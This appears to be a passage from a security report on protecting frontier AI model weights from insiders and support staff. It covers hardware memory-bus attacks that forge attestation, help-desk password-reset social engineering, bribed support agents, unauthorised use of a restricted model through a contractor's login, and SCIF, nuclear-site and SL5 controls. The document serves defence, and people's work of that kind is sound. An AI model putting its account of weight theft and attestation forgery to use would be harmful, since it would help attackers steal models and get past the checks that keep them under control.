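WireTap and TEE.fail exploited the fact that the same data, stored at the same address, always looks the same once encrypted. An observer who sees enough of the encrypted data can work out some of the contents without breaking the encryption. Chuang and colleagues say Intel's earlier design used a stronger method but could protect only 512 megabytes, and that Intel gave up that method to protect as much as a terabyte.

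The researchers attacked a fully updated Intel server and extracted the secret used to certify the chip's signatures. This let them sign attestation reports for any machine, including an unprotected one. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from a different computer, and ran AI workloads without any protection. They recovered signing keys from inside a protected machine running on AMD's latest processors.

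The false report is the more serious result for model weights. The researchers didn't read the memory of an AI chip, which holds the weights during use. But a company that releases its decryption key to any server with a valid report could send the weights to the attacker's own machine without seeing anything unusual, so the thief wouldn't need to smuggle out 2 terabytes of data.

A bribed technician could fit the board but couldn't complete these attacks alone. The attacker must also control the server's operating software, as *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) points out about TEE.fail. A landlord has both kinds of access. A state agency that has hacked the landlord's management systems could also get both by having a technician spend a few minutes at the rack, which the technician might see as a small favour. This second case fits RAND's two highest classes of attacker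 rather well.

### What the chip makers say

Intel and AMD do not dispute the results, but say their products don't promise protection against physical attacks. Intel (2025) responded to the first two attacks by pointing to a 2021 paper in which it had said this, and declined to list them as vulnerabilities. It recommended a stronger memory setting on newer processors against attacks like Battering RAM, and advised customers to understand how well a platform's owner protects it physically. Intel's position did not change after the TEE.fail attack (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025). In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said that it can't fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update.

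The makers designed these features for guarded data centres, and most of the systems that Chuang and colleagues broke belonged to blockchain networks, where a stranger can run a server at home. But companies buy confidential computing largely so that they don't have to trust the cloud provider. The *AMD SEV-SNP* primer argues that the attacks confirm the decision to exclude physical attacks from the security guarantee. The documentation does exclude them, but that doesn't help a tenant who assumed that technicians no longer posed a risk.

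The attacks have improved since. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), by a team from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, demonstrated an interposer that tampers with DDR5 traffic and costs $159 in parts. It makes some updates to memory disappear, so the processor goes on using old data. The encryption doesn't catch this because it checks that data is genuine, but not that it is current. Earlier DDR5 equipment was bulky and slowed the memory down, which defenders could notice, but the DDRop interposer runs at full speed.

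| Attack | Server memory | Reported equipment cost | What the researchers broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | DDR4 | Under €50 | Memory protected by Intel SGX; AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap, 2025 | DDR4 | Up to about $1,000 | Intel SGX, including its attestation keys |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX attestation, keys on AMD SEV-SNP, and NVIDIA's attestation check |
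| DDRop, 2026 | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Memory and attestation on Intel TDX; also works against Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |

The DDRop team read another customer's protected memory on Intel TDX and then restored it, leaving no sign of tampering. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that they showed this only in TDX's default setting. In the stronger setting, they could still forge the report for a machine of their own. The attacker needs brief physical access only once and can do everything afterwards through software. De Meulemeester and colleagues write that the people who could get this access include rogue technicians and contractors with access to the racks, and anyone who handles the equipment in transit.

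Physical access isn't the only way in, either: *Mior* (2026), also from September, describes a break of AMD's protected machines by software alone.

### What a tenant can do about it

*TEE Anchor* (2026) calls it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix, though that would be the best solution. It adds that machines in tightly guarded data centres resist these attacks better, so security still depends on guards, cameras and door records.

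Attestation reports now mainly prove what software a machine is running, but attestation could also take account of where the machine is. Work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden showed that an attacker could divert a connection meant for a genuine server to a compromised one. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the team tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection and that none of them stopped the attack. Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers accept only processors known to be in secure places. That is awkward for a blockchain with thousands of strangers, but much easier for an AI company that rents a few large sites and can list every processor in them. The list would stop a forged report from a machine elsewhere, provided the company also checks each chip's identity, but it wouldn't stop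 a technician from tampering with a server on the list.

Thiergart and colleagues conclude that current chips fall short of SL5. They note that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, and that NVIDIA's Blackwell depends on the main processor's protected environment to isolate memory and check code. An attack on an Intel server could therefore undermine confidence in an NVIDIA chip beside it. In their draft, they call for AI chips that block access from the rest of the server on their own, keep keys in a separate secure component, and detect tampering, possibly responding by erasing their contents. Buyers would test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery.

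Chip makers must design in such features years ahead, and the draft leaves open whether suitable chips will exist in time. Nevo proposes that the US government license some of its anti-tamper technology, which it has been reluctant to share, and cites insiders with legitimate physical access as one reason to use it. Nevo also judges that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states, and proposes a set of government-owned sites costing tens of billions of dollars, starting with small pilots that run finished models and do no large-scale training.

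Until then, a company can combine weaker measures. It can seal server cases, photograph the inside of a sample of machines for later comparison, and take a server out of service after any unexplained visit until someone has inspected it. It can also assign repair and administration to different people, so that an attack that needs both kinds of access requires two people to cooperate.

### Sabotage through power and cooling

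Chips in a large training run work in step, so the failure of a small part can halt the rest. A rack of current AI chips draws about 120 kilowatts, enough to warm 100 litres of water by 30 degrees in under two minutes. If the cooling stops, the machines shut themselves down to avoid damage.

Developers save checkpoints because hardware fails so often, so after a simple power cut they can restart from the last one and lose only the work done since. Damage to the equipment is worse, because a large power transformer can take years to replace.

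The best-documented cases are accidents. In May 2017 British Airways stranded about 75,000 passengers after an engineer disconnected a power supply at a data centre near Heathrow. The airline's parent company said that most of the damage came from the surge when the power returned. In November 2025 a cooling failure at a data centre near Chicago stopped trading on CME Group's futures markets for about ten hours. CME had sold the site to CyrusOne in 2016 and rented space in it. According to press reports, staff and contractors there had not followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. Someone who meant harm could have done the same thing, and it would have been hard to prove intent.

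In April 2007, Lonnie Denison, a contract computer worker at the organisation that runs most of California's electricity grid, deliberately cut power to its data centre with the emergency switch after a dispute with his employer. He later pleaded guilty. The grid kept running, but about twenty specialists needed some seven hours to restore the computers. According to press reports, managers had already closed his computer account, but his badge still opened the doors.

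Companies can reduce this risk by cancelling badges and accounts at the same time, assigning two people to work that could cut the power, and keeping building controls off the networks that suppliers use. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether separate high-security areas may share power, cooling and fire suppression. Sharing is cheaper, but it means a contractor working on one area's supply can affect the others, perhaps without entering them.

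### Corrupting a run

Thiergart also warns of covert sabotage that takes effect gradually and wastes computing power without anyone knowing why. Owners are less likely to notice this than a run that stops.

The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, did something similar at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. It changed the speed of the centrifuges until many broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Yahoo News reported in 2019 that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence got into the plant by posing as a mechanic from a maintenance company. No government has confirmed that account. If it is right, the operation needed both elaborate software and a person with an ordinary reason to be near the machines, much as the memory attacks do.

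The clearest known case of sabotage against AI training involved a research intern rather than support staff. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed the intern for maliciously interfering with a team's model training, and then sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. It said that its commercial products were unaffected and that reports of far larger losses were exaggerated. The intern already had an account on the cluster. Nobody has publicly documented a technician, electrician or cooling engineer corrupting a training run. It would be difficult to do through cables and spare parts alone, because a faulty component usually causes a crash or an obvious error, and steering a model towards a chosen behaviour requires access to its data or code.

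Developers also have good reason to look for corrupted calculations because chips sometimes return wrong results without reporting an error. In its 2023 report on the first Gemini models, Google said it expected such errors to affect training every week or two. Its engineers looked for them by repeating calculations that should have given identical results and by testing idle machines for faults. The same checks would expose some kinds of tampering, though a careful saboteur could make the tampering look like an ordinary fault. If there is an accurate record of who opened which server and when, engineers can compare the errors with it.

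## Help desks, assistants, recruiters and outsourced support

Help desk agents, executive assistants, recruiters and customer support agents interest attackers because they have delegated authority, which is permission to act for someone else or to decide what someone else can do. They may never see a server, whereas technicians and cooling engineers matter to security because they work beside the machines.

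A help desk agent normally can't open a researcher's files but can issue the researcher a new password, and anyone who has that password can sign in as the researcher. An executive assistant often reads a manager's email, writes in the manager's name, books rooms and signs in visitors. Many online services send password reset links by email, so anyone who controls the mailbox may be able to take over the manager's other accounts. The manager's calendar shows who will meet where, information that the engineer accused in the OpenAI recorder case allegedly tried to get.

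Recruiters start the process that gives a stranger a badge and a company laptop. They also open documents all day that strangers send with job applications. Customer support agents look up the records of people who ask for help, and at an AI company those records may include what customers typed into the model.

Companies can't remove these powers without stopping work, so protection has to come from checks on each use. For example, an engineer who loses a login at 2 a.m. during a training run needs someone who can restore it.

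### An account reset, step by step

Suppose an engineer loses both the phone and the hardware key that they use to log in, and asks the help desk for replacements. A careful company has a check at each stage:

1. **The request.** The agent first sends the engineer to a self-service tool, which accepts a spare key or a recovery code that the engineer stored earlier. An impostor has neither, and the honest engineer no longer needs the agent.
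2. **Identity.** If the tool doesn't help, the agent has to find out who is calling. A manager's name or an employee number proves little, because a caller can often find both online. Callers can also fake phone numbers, and AI tools can copy voices. It is safer for the agent to hang up and call the number already on file, to bring the manager into a video call, or to ask the engineer to come to an office with a passport.
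3. **The new password.** The agent sends it to the manager or to a device the company already knows, and never reads it out to the caller.
4. **The new key.** Cancelling the old hardware key and registering another is the riskiest step, because it hands the strongest login protection to whoever is asking. A second member of staff can approve it, or the company can impose a waiting period.
5. **The notice.** The system tells the engineer and the manager about the change. The US standards agency NIST requires such a notice in its guidelines on digital identity. An email to the engineer's work account is a poor choice on its own, because an impostor who has just received the password can read and delete it.
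6. **The first login.** The company's systems refuse any computer that the IT department doesn't manage, so the impostor also needs one of the company's laptops.
7. **Sensitive access.** The engineer's right to read model weights lapses after a reset until someone confirms it in person.

A phone agent controls the early steps but cannot influence the last two if the company has built them into its systems. This matters because help desks often judge agents by how fast they finish calls. A caller who claims to be a senior researcher with a failing training run can put a lot of pressure on a night-shift contractor, but that pressure is much less effective if the contractor cannot skip the check.

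### Clorox and Cognizant

Clorox, the US maker of bleach and other household products, says that nearly all of these checks failed on 11 August 2023, when a hacker phoned its help desk. The IT services company Cognizant had run the help desk for more than a decade. Clorox sued Cognizant in a California state court in July 2025. The account below is Clorox's, and Cognizant disputes who was to blame.

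Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) describes the procedure Clorox had given the agents. They were to send callers to a self-service tool called MyID. If it was unavailable, they had to ask for the manager's name and the caller's MyID user name, then email both the employee and the manager.

According to The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*, the caller asked for a new password for an employee's Okta account, which controls logins to other systems. The agent told the caller to connect to Clorox's private network first. The caller had no password for that either, so the agent reset both. The caller then said that Microsoft's second login step wasn't working, and the agent reset that too. In further calls that day, agents reset the Microsoft step and the Okta login again and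 changed the phone number for text-message codes. Clorox says that no agent checked the caller's identity or sent the emails.

The hacker used the first account to learn about the company and then targeted a second employee, who worked in IT security. The hacker got that person's login, which had far wider access, through more calls to the help desk. Clorox says it noticed the intruder after three hours, but had to take its systems offline, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand.

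Clorox puts the damage at $380 million, including $49 million for repairs and other recovery work. It has received $100 million from insurers. Press reports link the attack to Scattered Spider, a loose group of young hackers known for such calls, although The Record notes that no group has claimed responsibility. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) draws on a copy of the suit, in which Clorox's lawyers wrote that the caller asked for credentials "and Cognizant handed the credentials right over."

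Cognizant blames Clorox. Its chief communications officer, Jeff DeMarrais, told CRN that Clorox had an "inept internal cybersecurity system" and had hired Cognizant only for a narrow range of help desk work, which Cognizant "reasonably performed" (*Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*). This doesn't explain the calls, which Clorox says it has on tape, but it may help explain how a few phone calls could stop a large manufacturer. Even an agent who followed the backup procedure would have accepted a manager's name and a user name as proof of identity. If Clorox's systems had limited what a freshly reset account could do, the hacker would have had much more trouble after the calls.

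The court has not decided who is right. In March 2026 a judge dismissed Clorox's claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit proceed, as Atkins (2026) reported in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*. The companies' 2013 contract capped what Cognizant could owe, except in cases of gross negligence. Lawyers at Hunton point out in *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?* that the court treated password resets as a critical security function rather than low-level administrative work. An AI company that outsources its help desk therefore has a reason to write the checks and the penalties into the contract. The penalties would be of little help after a theft of weights, however, because no payment could remove the thief's copy.

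### Bribed support agents at Coinbase

Some support workers for Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, knowingly broke the rules. Coinbase (2025) told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that on 11 May 2025 it received an email from someone who claimed to have customer data and internal documents and demanded money to keep them private. The company concluded that the sender had paid several contractors or employees in support jobs outside the United States to collect the information from systems they used at work.

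In the months before the email, Coinbase's security monitoring had caught some of these agents opening records without a business reason, and the company had dismissed them. It concluded that the incidents belonged to a single campaign only after the email arrived. A company can catch each bribed worker without identifying the person paying them, so investigators need to ask dismissed agents who made the offer and check whether colleagues received it too.

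The agents gave away names, addresses, the last four digits of social security numbers, images of passports and driving licences, and account balances. They could not see passwords or the private keys that control customers' money. According to Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), the criminals wanted a list of people to call so that they could pose as Coinbase staff and persuade customers to send them cryptocurrency. They also demanded $20 million from the company, which refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction.

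Coinbase said the theft affected less than 1% of its monthly trading customers, or a little over 69,000 people. It estimated the cost at $180 million to $400 million. The cryptocurrency news site Atlas21 gives a later figure of $307 million in *India* (2026).

Many of Coinbase's agents worked for TaskUs, a Texas outsourcing company with a service centre in Indore, India. Infosecurity Magazine's *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges* describes a suit in which five Coinbase customers accuse TaskUs of failing to protect their data. Fortune (2025) reported in September that, according to the plaintiffs, criminals paid $200 for each photograph of a customer's account, one agent sometimes took 200 photographs in a day, and her phone held data on more than 10,000 customers. The plaintiffs also say that team leaders took part. Those figures imply up to $40,000 for one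 day's work, which is hard to believe, and nobody has tested them at trial. TaskUs denies negligence. It says it identified two people who took data, and that the same criminals also targeted other companies that worked for Coinbase.

If agents did photograph their screens, software that watches for downloads would have missed it. The searches still leave a log, which is presumably how Coinbase spotted agents opening accounts they had no reason to see. A company can also restrict agents to the records of customers who have a request open, and limit how many records each agent sees in a shift. Some support centres make staff leave their phones in lockers.

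Many people besides the guilty lost their jobs. An earlier report in *Fortune* (2025) says that TaskUs laid off 226 people who worked for Coinbase in Indore in January 2025, while Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach* to customers refers to "a small number of individuals". *Fortune* attributes the agents' vulnerability to their low pay. Better pay would probably make small bribes less tempting, and workers with jobs worth keeping have more reason to report an offer. Laying off a whole site weakens that incentive.

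In December 2025, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, announced that police in India had arrested a former customer service agent, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

### A secretary's desk at Coca-Cola

Joya Williams was an executive assistant to Coca-Cola's global brand director in Atlanta and handled confidential papers as part of her job. In May 2006 PepsiCo received a letter in a Coca-Cola envelope from a man who called himself Dirk and offered to sell secrets. PepsiCo passed the letter to Coca-Cola, which called the FBI.

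The letter came from Ibrahim Dimson, an accomplice of Williams. Dimson sent 14 pages of Coca-Cola documents marked confidential to an undercover FBI agent posing as a buyer. In June the agent paid him $30,000 for more documents and a sample of a drink that Coca-Cola had not yet launched, then offered $1.5 million for the rest. A camera at Williams's desk had recorded her going through files, putting papers into bags and a container into her own bag. The FBI arrested Williams, Dimson and a third accomplice on 5 July.

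Dimson and the third accomplice pleaded guilty. Williams denied the charge, and a jury convicted her of conspiracy in February 2007. She received eight years in prison, and Dimson received five. An appeals court upheld Williams's conviction and sentence in 2008.

Williams didn't need to deceive anyone or break into anything to get the documents. The camera was useful only because investigators knew from PepsiCo's report that someone was leaking. If PepsiCo had kept quiet, Coca-Cola might not have learned of the thefts until a rival released a similar drink.

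An AI company can't count on that kind of luck. A US competitor that received a stolen checkpoint by post would probably call its lawyers and then the FBI, since using it would expose the company to prosecution, but a foreign intelligence service would not. Its officers would also be more likely than Dimson to approach the assistant instead of waiting for a letter. The documents a modern assistant handles are mostly files in a manager's account, and a company can record who opens them. It can also give the assistant access to the calendar and ordinary mail while keeping research papers in a system the assistant can't open.

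### North Korean workers under false names

A recruiter can also let an attacker in by hiring them. For several years North Korea has had IT workers, often based in China or Russia, apply for remote jobs at Western companies under stolen or invented identities. They usually work as software developers, sometimes through a staffing agency, and seem to be there mainly to earn money for the government. Helpers in the United States run what investigators call laptop farms, homes where they receive the company laptops and keep them switched on and connected so that the workers can use them from abroad.

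The largest case to reach sentencing was that of Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm at her home in Arizona. The US Department of Justice said the scheme used the stolen identities of 68 people, placed workers at 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million. Investigators seized more than 90 laptops from her home. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

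Three weeks earlier the department had announced searches of 29 suspected laptop farms in 16 states. In one related case, prosecutors said that workers had obtained jobs at more than 100 US companies, and that somebody overseas had used a company laptop to reach files at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Some of the files contained export-controlled technical data. Of the North Korean cases, this is the closest to a theft from an AI developer, and the person who reached the files got in by posing as an ordinary employee. In April 2026 a federal court sentenced two New Jersey men who had helped run the scheme, one to nine years and the other to seven years and eight months.

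Prosecutors have also charged smaller helpers. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced five guilty pleas in schemes that had affected more than 136 US companies. One of the five, a Ukrainian who had sold stolen identities to the North Korean workers, was sentenced to five years in prison in February 2026. Most of the workers are beyond the reach of US courts, so these cases punish the people who help make their false identities look real.

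Recruiters catch many fraudulent applicants. Amazon's chief security officer said in December 2025 that the company had blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024. KnowBe4, which trains other companies' staff in security, hired one in 2024 after four video interviews. The applicant had passed the background check by using a real American's identity. The new employee's laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived, and KnowBe4's security team cut it off within about 25 minutes.

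AI has made the deception easier to keep up. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used Claude to prepare for interviews and then do the technical work, which some of them apparently could not have done without it.

The cheapest countermeasure is to meet new employees in person. If they have to collect their laptops in person, with a passport, an impostor abroad has to send someone who matches the face from the interviews. A company can also refuse to change the delivery address after the job offer, and compare the person on camera in the first weeks with the one who interviewed. Frontier AI companies do much of their research in a few offices, which makes these checks fairly easy for their own staff. They have less control over contractors that hire remotely on their behalf. A contractor may use its own recruiters and be under pressure to fill positions, and the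 AI company may know the new worker only by a user name.

### The contractor's login and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had a problem with a contractor's access in April 2026. It had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It allowed only selected organisations to use the model, so that they could find weaknesses in their own systems. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had started using the model the day it was announced.

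The report relied on an unnamed person and on documents. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration. One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group reportedly combined that person's login with details from a data breach at Mercor, which supplies AI developers with workers to train their models, and guessed where the new model was.

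An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, which the company did not confirm.

The reports describe people using the model, although *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) calls this a leak. The group could send the model text and read its answers, but the weights stayed on servers that the group had no reported access to. Anthropic could therefore still close the account and examine the record of everything the group had asked.

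Unauthorised use is still harmful when a company has restricted a model because of what it can do. The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks, partly to escape detection. If so, monitoring for dangerous requests would have been a poor way to find it. Someone with access for long enough can also train another model on the answers. This method, called distillation, passes on some of the original's ability without any of its weights.

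David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, so somebody was bound to share it. Lindner also took the episode as a sign that China already had the model, but that is a weaker point, a guess that no public evidence supports. An AI company can tie each login, including its contractors' logins, to one person's hardware key and one managed computer, and a forum member would then have much less to share.

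### What would have to differ for weights

The people in these cases took customer records, documents, a drink sample, salaries and the use of a model. Clorox lost mainly time and sales. Most of what they stole was small enough to photograph or put in a bag, and the worker who gave it away could usually see it during ordinary work. Model weights are too large to take this way, and these workers would not ordinarily see them. If the agent had taken the 200 photographs a day that the Coinbase customers describe, and each had captured 5,000 characters of a 2-terabyte file at one byte per character, copying the file would have taken about 5,500 years.

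An attacker using this route to get weights would first need the login of one of the few people allowed to read the file. At Clorox, the hacker went from an ordinary employee's account to a privileged one in a few calls, so a company can't assume a breach is minor because the first victim has little access. System administrators are the obvious targets. Edward Snowden, who copied secret files from the US National Security Agency, was a contractor with an administrator's access.

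The company's systems would then have to accept the login from an unfamiliar computer and release the file on one person's authority. If a second employee must approve the transfer before the weights can leave, the attacker has to fool or bribe someone else as well. The approver's account also needs protection from the same help desk, or the attacker can call again and have that account reset too.

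Clorox says it found its intruder in three hours, which is quick by most companies' standards. In that time, an intruder with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy a 2-terabyte model more than six times. Limits on outgoing traffic therefore have to apply even when the login appears legitimate.

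## Zones, escorts and the two-person rule

Limits on outgoing network traffic do little to stop someone with physical access to the server. Intelligence agencies and nuclear sites have dealt with this problem for decades. They need cleaners, plumbers and air-conditioning technicians, but they can't investigate all of them as thoroughly as an analyst or a reactor operator. Most of these organizations divide the site into zones. A small group of vetted people can move freely in the innermost zone, and everyone else needs an escort there.

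### A room for secrets

The US government keeps its most sensitive intelligence in Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), which are rooms or buildings built for the purpose under the directive ICD 705. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center publishes the building rules in its *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021).

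The standard SCIF wall has three layers of plasterboard on studs, with sound insulation between them. Unlike many office partitions, it runs from the true floor to the true ceiling, past the ceiling tiles, and the builders seal every gap. A SCIF has one main entrance. All its outer doors close by themselves and have alarms, and large air ducts usually have steel bars.

How fast guards must respond to an alarm at a SCIF depends on how secret material is stored there. In closed storage, staff lock all of it in approved safes before they leave, and guards have 15 minutes. In open storage, material stays out on desks or shelves, and guards have five minutes, or 15 if the SCIF has outer layers of protection, such as a fenced compound or a building with its own access controls. Without those layers, an open-storage SCIF also needs plywood or steel mesh inside its walls to slow down anyone breaking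 through.

A model that runs around the clock can't be locked in a safe at night, so an AI data centre is closer to open storage. Even a five-minute response to an alarm may be too slow there, because someone who knows the equipment could remove a drive or open a server in less time. The company would still know from the alarm which machines to stop trusting.

A government accrediting official must approve the design and the security plan before the construction contract is awarded, and decides at the end whether the room may hold secrets. A different person, the site security manager, inspects the work in progress and reports violations to that official within three business days. The Center also cautions that prefabricated secure rooms advertised as ready for accreditation may not be.

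### Checks on the builders

In the United States, the checks on construction workers are fairly light. American companies should do the work with US citizens and may also use permanent residents. Employing anyone else requires extra precautions, which the site security manager records in the plan. Identity checks, random searches and vehicle inspections are listed as measures to consider.

The rules for SCIFs abroad are much stricter, and they address problems like the Moscow embassy's. Uncleared workers give their fingerprints and personal details where local law allows. They may do heavy work such as demolition and laying the main utility lines, but on most sites Americans with security clearances close up the walls and paint them. Construction surveillance technicians, who hold Top Secret clearances and are trained in both surveillance and the building trades, watch the uncleared crews.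 Buyers pick hard-to-inspect materials from a supplier's ordinary stock, without warning the supplier or revealing what the materials are for, and try not to use the same shop repeatedly. If a worker leaves the project under unusual circumstances, the site security manager reports it.

An AI company could hardly apply the overseas rules to a campus with several thousand builders, but it could apply them to the few rooms that will hold weights, during the weeks when crews are closing the walls. The domestic rules are based on the assumption that builders pose less risk at American sites. That seems reasonable for most offices, but less so for a building that a top-priority foreign operation might target from the day of the planning application.

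### Cleaners and repair crews in a SCIF

Once a SCIF is in use, people without clearance may enter only with a cleared escort, who must keep them in view the whole time. The SCIF's security officer briefs each escort and decides case by case how many visitors one escort can handle. An escort has little control over what other staff say, so warning lights or signs show that an uncleared person is present, and staff can then cover papers and change the subject.

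The visitor log records each person's name, employer, citizenship, purpose, contact and time of visit, and the security officer keeps it for two years. Firefighters and paramedics don't have to wait for these details to be recorded. Staff escort them as far as practical, and any responders who see something secret sign a statement about it afterwards.

The rules for repairs in a SCIF address risks like the one in the story of the Soviet embassy's photocopier. A SCIF should use maintenance staff with the right clearance where possible. The security officer controls the passwords to the service mode of copiers and other machines, and staff control diagnostic computers so that secret data doesn't leave on them. Before a worn-out copier leaves, someone erases its memory and removes its storage.

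Other governments have similar rules. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, requires clearances and briefings for anyone who enters a top secret area alone, and treats recording escorted visits as standard practice.

### Nuclear sites and the people who work there

Thousands of welders, electricians and cleaners come to a US nuclear power plant when it shuts down to refuel, too many to escort individually. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule 10 CFR 73.56 therefore lets plants authorise contractors as well as employees to work unescorted. Applicants undergo a psychological assessment and checks of their identity, employment, credit and criminal history. The plant repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years, and every three years for people in the most sensitive jobs.

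Between those checks, plants rely on behaviour observation. Everyone with unescorted access learns what worrying changes in a colleague look like, takes a refresher about once a year and must report concerns. Supervisors review each person annually. Workers must also report their own arrests and court summonses, apart from minor matters such as speeding tickets. NIST supports this kind of monitoring in its security catalogue because some insider crimes follow long periods of visible resentment or conflict with colleagues. It adds that using personnel records to look for such signs raises serious privacy concerns.

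The burden is heaviest for contract workers, who may have to satisfy a new supervisor at each plant and can lose a season's income if one turns them down. The rule gives them some protection by requiring the plant to tell a rejected worker why and offer a review. An AI company that asks cleaners to report on each other should offer at least the same protection.

The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons sites, goes further with its Human Reliability Program (10 CFR 712). It covers people who work with nuclear weapons or large amounts of weapons-grade material, including some guards. They must requalify every year through supervisor and security reviews, medical and psychological evaluations, and random drug and alcohol tests. A supervisor who has doubts can take someone off sensitive work at once. The programme screens for illness and exhaustion as well as disloyalty, and guards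 probably fall asleep on duty more often than they take bribes.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) analyses insiders by their access, authority and knowledge in guidance it revised in 2020. It notes that insiders can choose when to act and can spread a theft over many small steps. A cleaner usually has access but little authority or knowledge. But over years of night shifts, a cleaner learns which alarms nobody answers, and that knowledge doesn't appear in a job description.

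The agency also defines the two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to be present for a sensitive action or to approve it beforehand. Under its definition, both must also be knowledgeable enough to notice unauthorised actions.

In August 2014, access checks alone did not stop someone from opening a valve at Belgium's Doel 4 reactor and draining about 65,000 litres of lubricating oil from the steam turbine. The turbine was in the conventional part of the plant, away from the nuclear fuel. It overheated, and the plant stayed shut for more than four months. Investigators suspected somebody with legitimate access but never publicly named a culprit. According to press reports, the operator, Electrabel, then stopped people from entering some parts of the plant alone and installed more cameras.

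### NIST's rules for outsiders

Few AI companies handle intelligence secrets or uranium, so most would start from NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US agencies must use and many companies adopt. Several of these controls directly concern support staff.

Organisations escort visitors where they judge it necessary, keep records of visits and check them for anything odd. For repairs (control MA-5), they keep a list of authorised maintenance firms and people. If a repairer lacks the required authorisation, someone who has it and is technically competent to supervise the work must do so. An optional stricter version has staff clear the machine's memory and remove or disconnect its storage before the repair.

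Control PS-7, which covers outside workers generally, requires the supplier to follow the customer's personnel rules and to tell the customer, within a set time, when someone with a badge or an account leaves or changes jobs. The notice requirement addresses a gap that Lonnie Denison exploited at the Californian grid operator, where his badge still worked after his computer account was closed. It is also cheap, and an AI company can add it to a cleaning contract this month, years before it could move into a building with SCIF walls.

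### Red Zones

The SL5 Standard is a set of additions to NIST's catalogue and uses SCIF construction as its base. Thiergart and colleagues take the terms Red Zone and Black Zone from SCIF practice. A Red Zone is an area where protected models may be stored or processed, and every computer with a network path to them must be inside one. A Black Zone has no network path to the models and may be in the same building. A researcher's computer in San Francisco would therefore have to be in a Red Zone if it connects to the protected network.

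Red Zones have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, sound insulation, shielding against stray radio signals and, where safety codes allow it, no windows. All equipment is wired. Each entrance is a vestibule, a small space between two interlocking doors, where sensors check that only one person is passing through and that person must give more than one proof of identity. The vestibule stops an intruder from following an employee who politely holds the door. It also stops workers from sharing a badge, which a tired crew might do without meaning harm.

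Only people at SenL-5, the highest of the Task Force's five levels of private vetting, may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. A SenL-5 holder must continuously escort everyone else and log all their activities. The same procedure applies to cleaners, vendors and staff at the next level down, SenL-4, including senior engineers.

The draft also requires two people to approve sensitive computer operations on the weights, and at least one must be a SenL-5 custodian. The National Security Agency announced a similar rule for its system administrators in June 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks. NIST suggests rotating such duties so that the same two people don't always work together, because two people who become close friends may stop checking each other.

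| Setting | Who may enter alone | Visitors per escort | What the escort must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCIF | People cleared for the secrets kept there | Security officer decides | Escort duties, from a briefing |
| US nuclear power plant | People with unescorted access authorisation | Up to 10, or 5 in the most vital areas | Which work the visitor may do there |
| NIST rules on repairs | Authorised maintenance staff | Organisation decides | Enough to supervise the repair |
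| SL5 Red Zone | Nobody alone; SenL-5 holders in pairs | No number given | Not specified in the escort rule |

The Task Force updated the document on 4 June 2026, according to *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), and kept the version number at 0.1. The building requirements did not change. The SL5 Task Force's *ICD 705 Facility Requirements* keeps the March wording on walls, alarms and zones, and its *Security Architecture Overview* keeps the March wording on vestibules and unescorted access.

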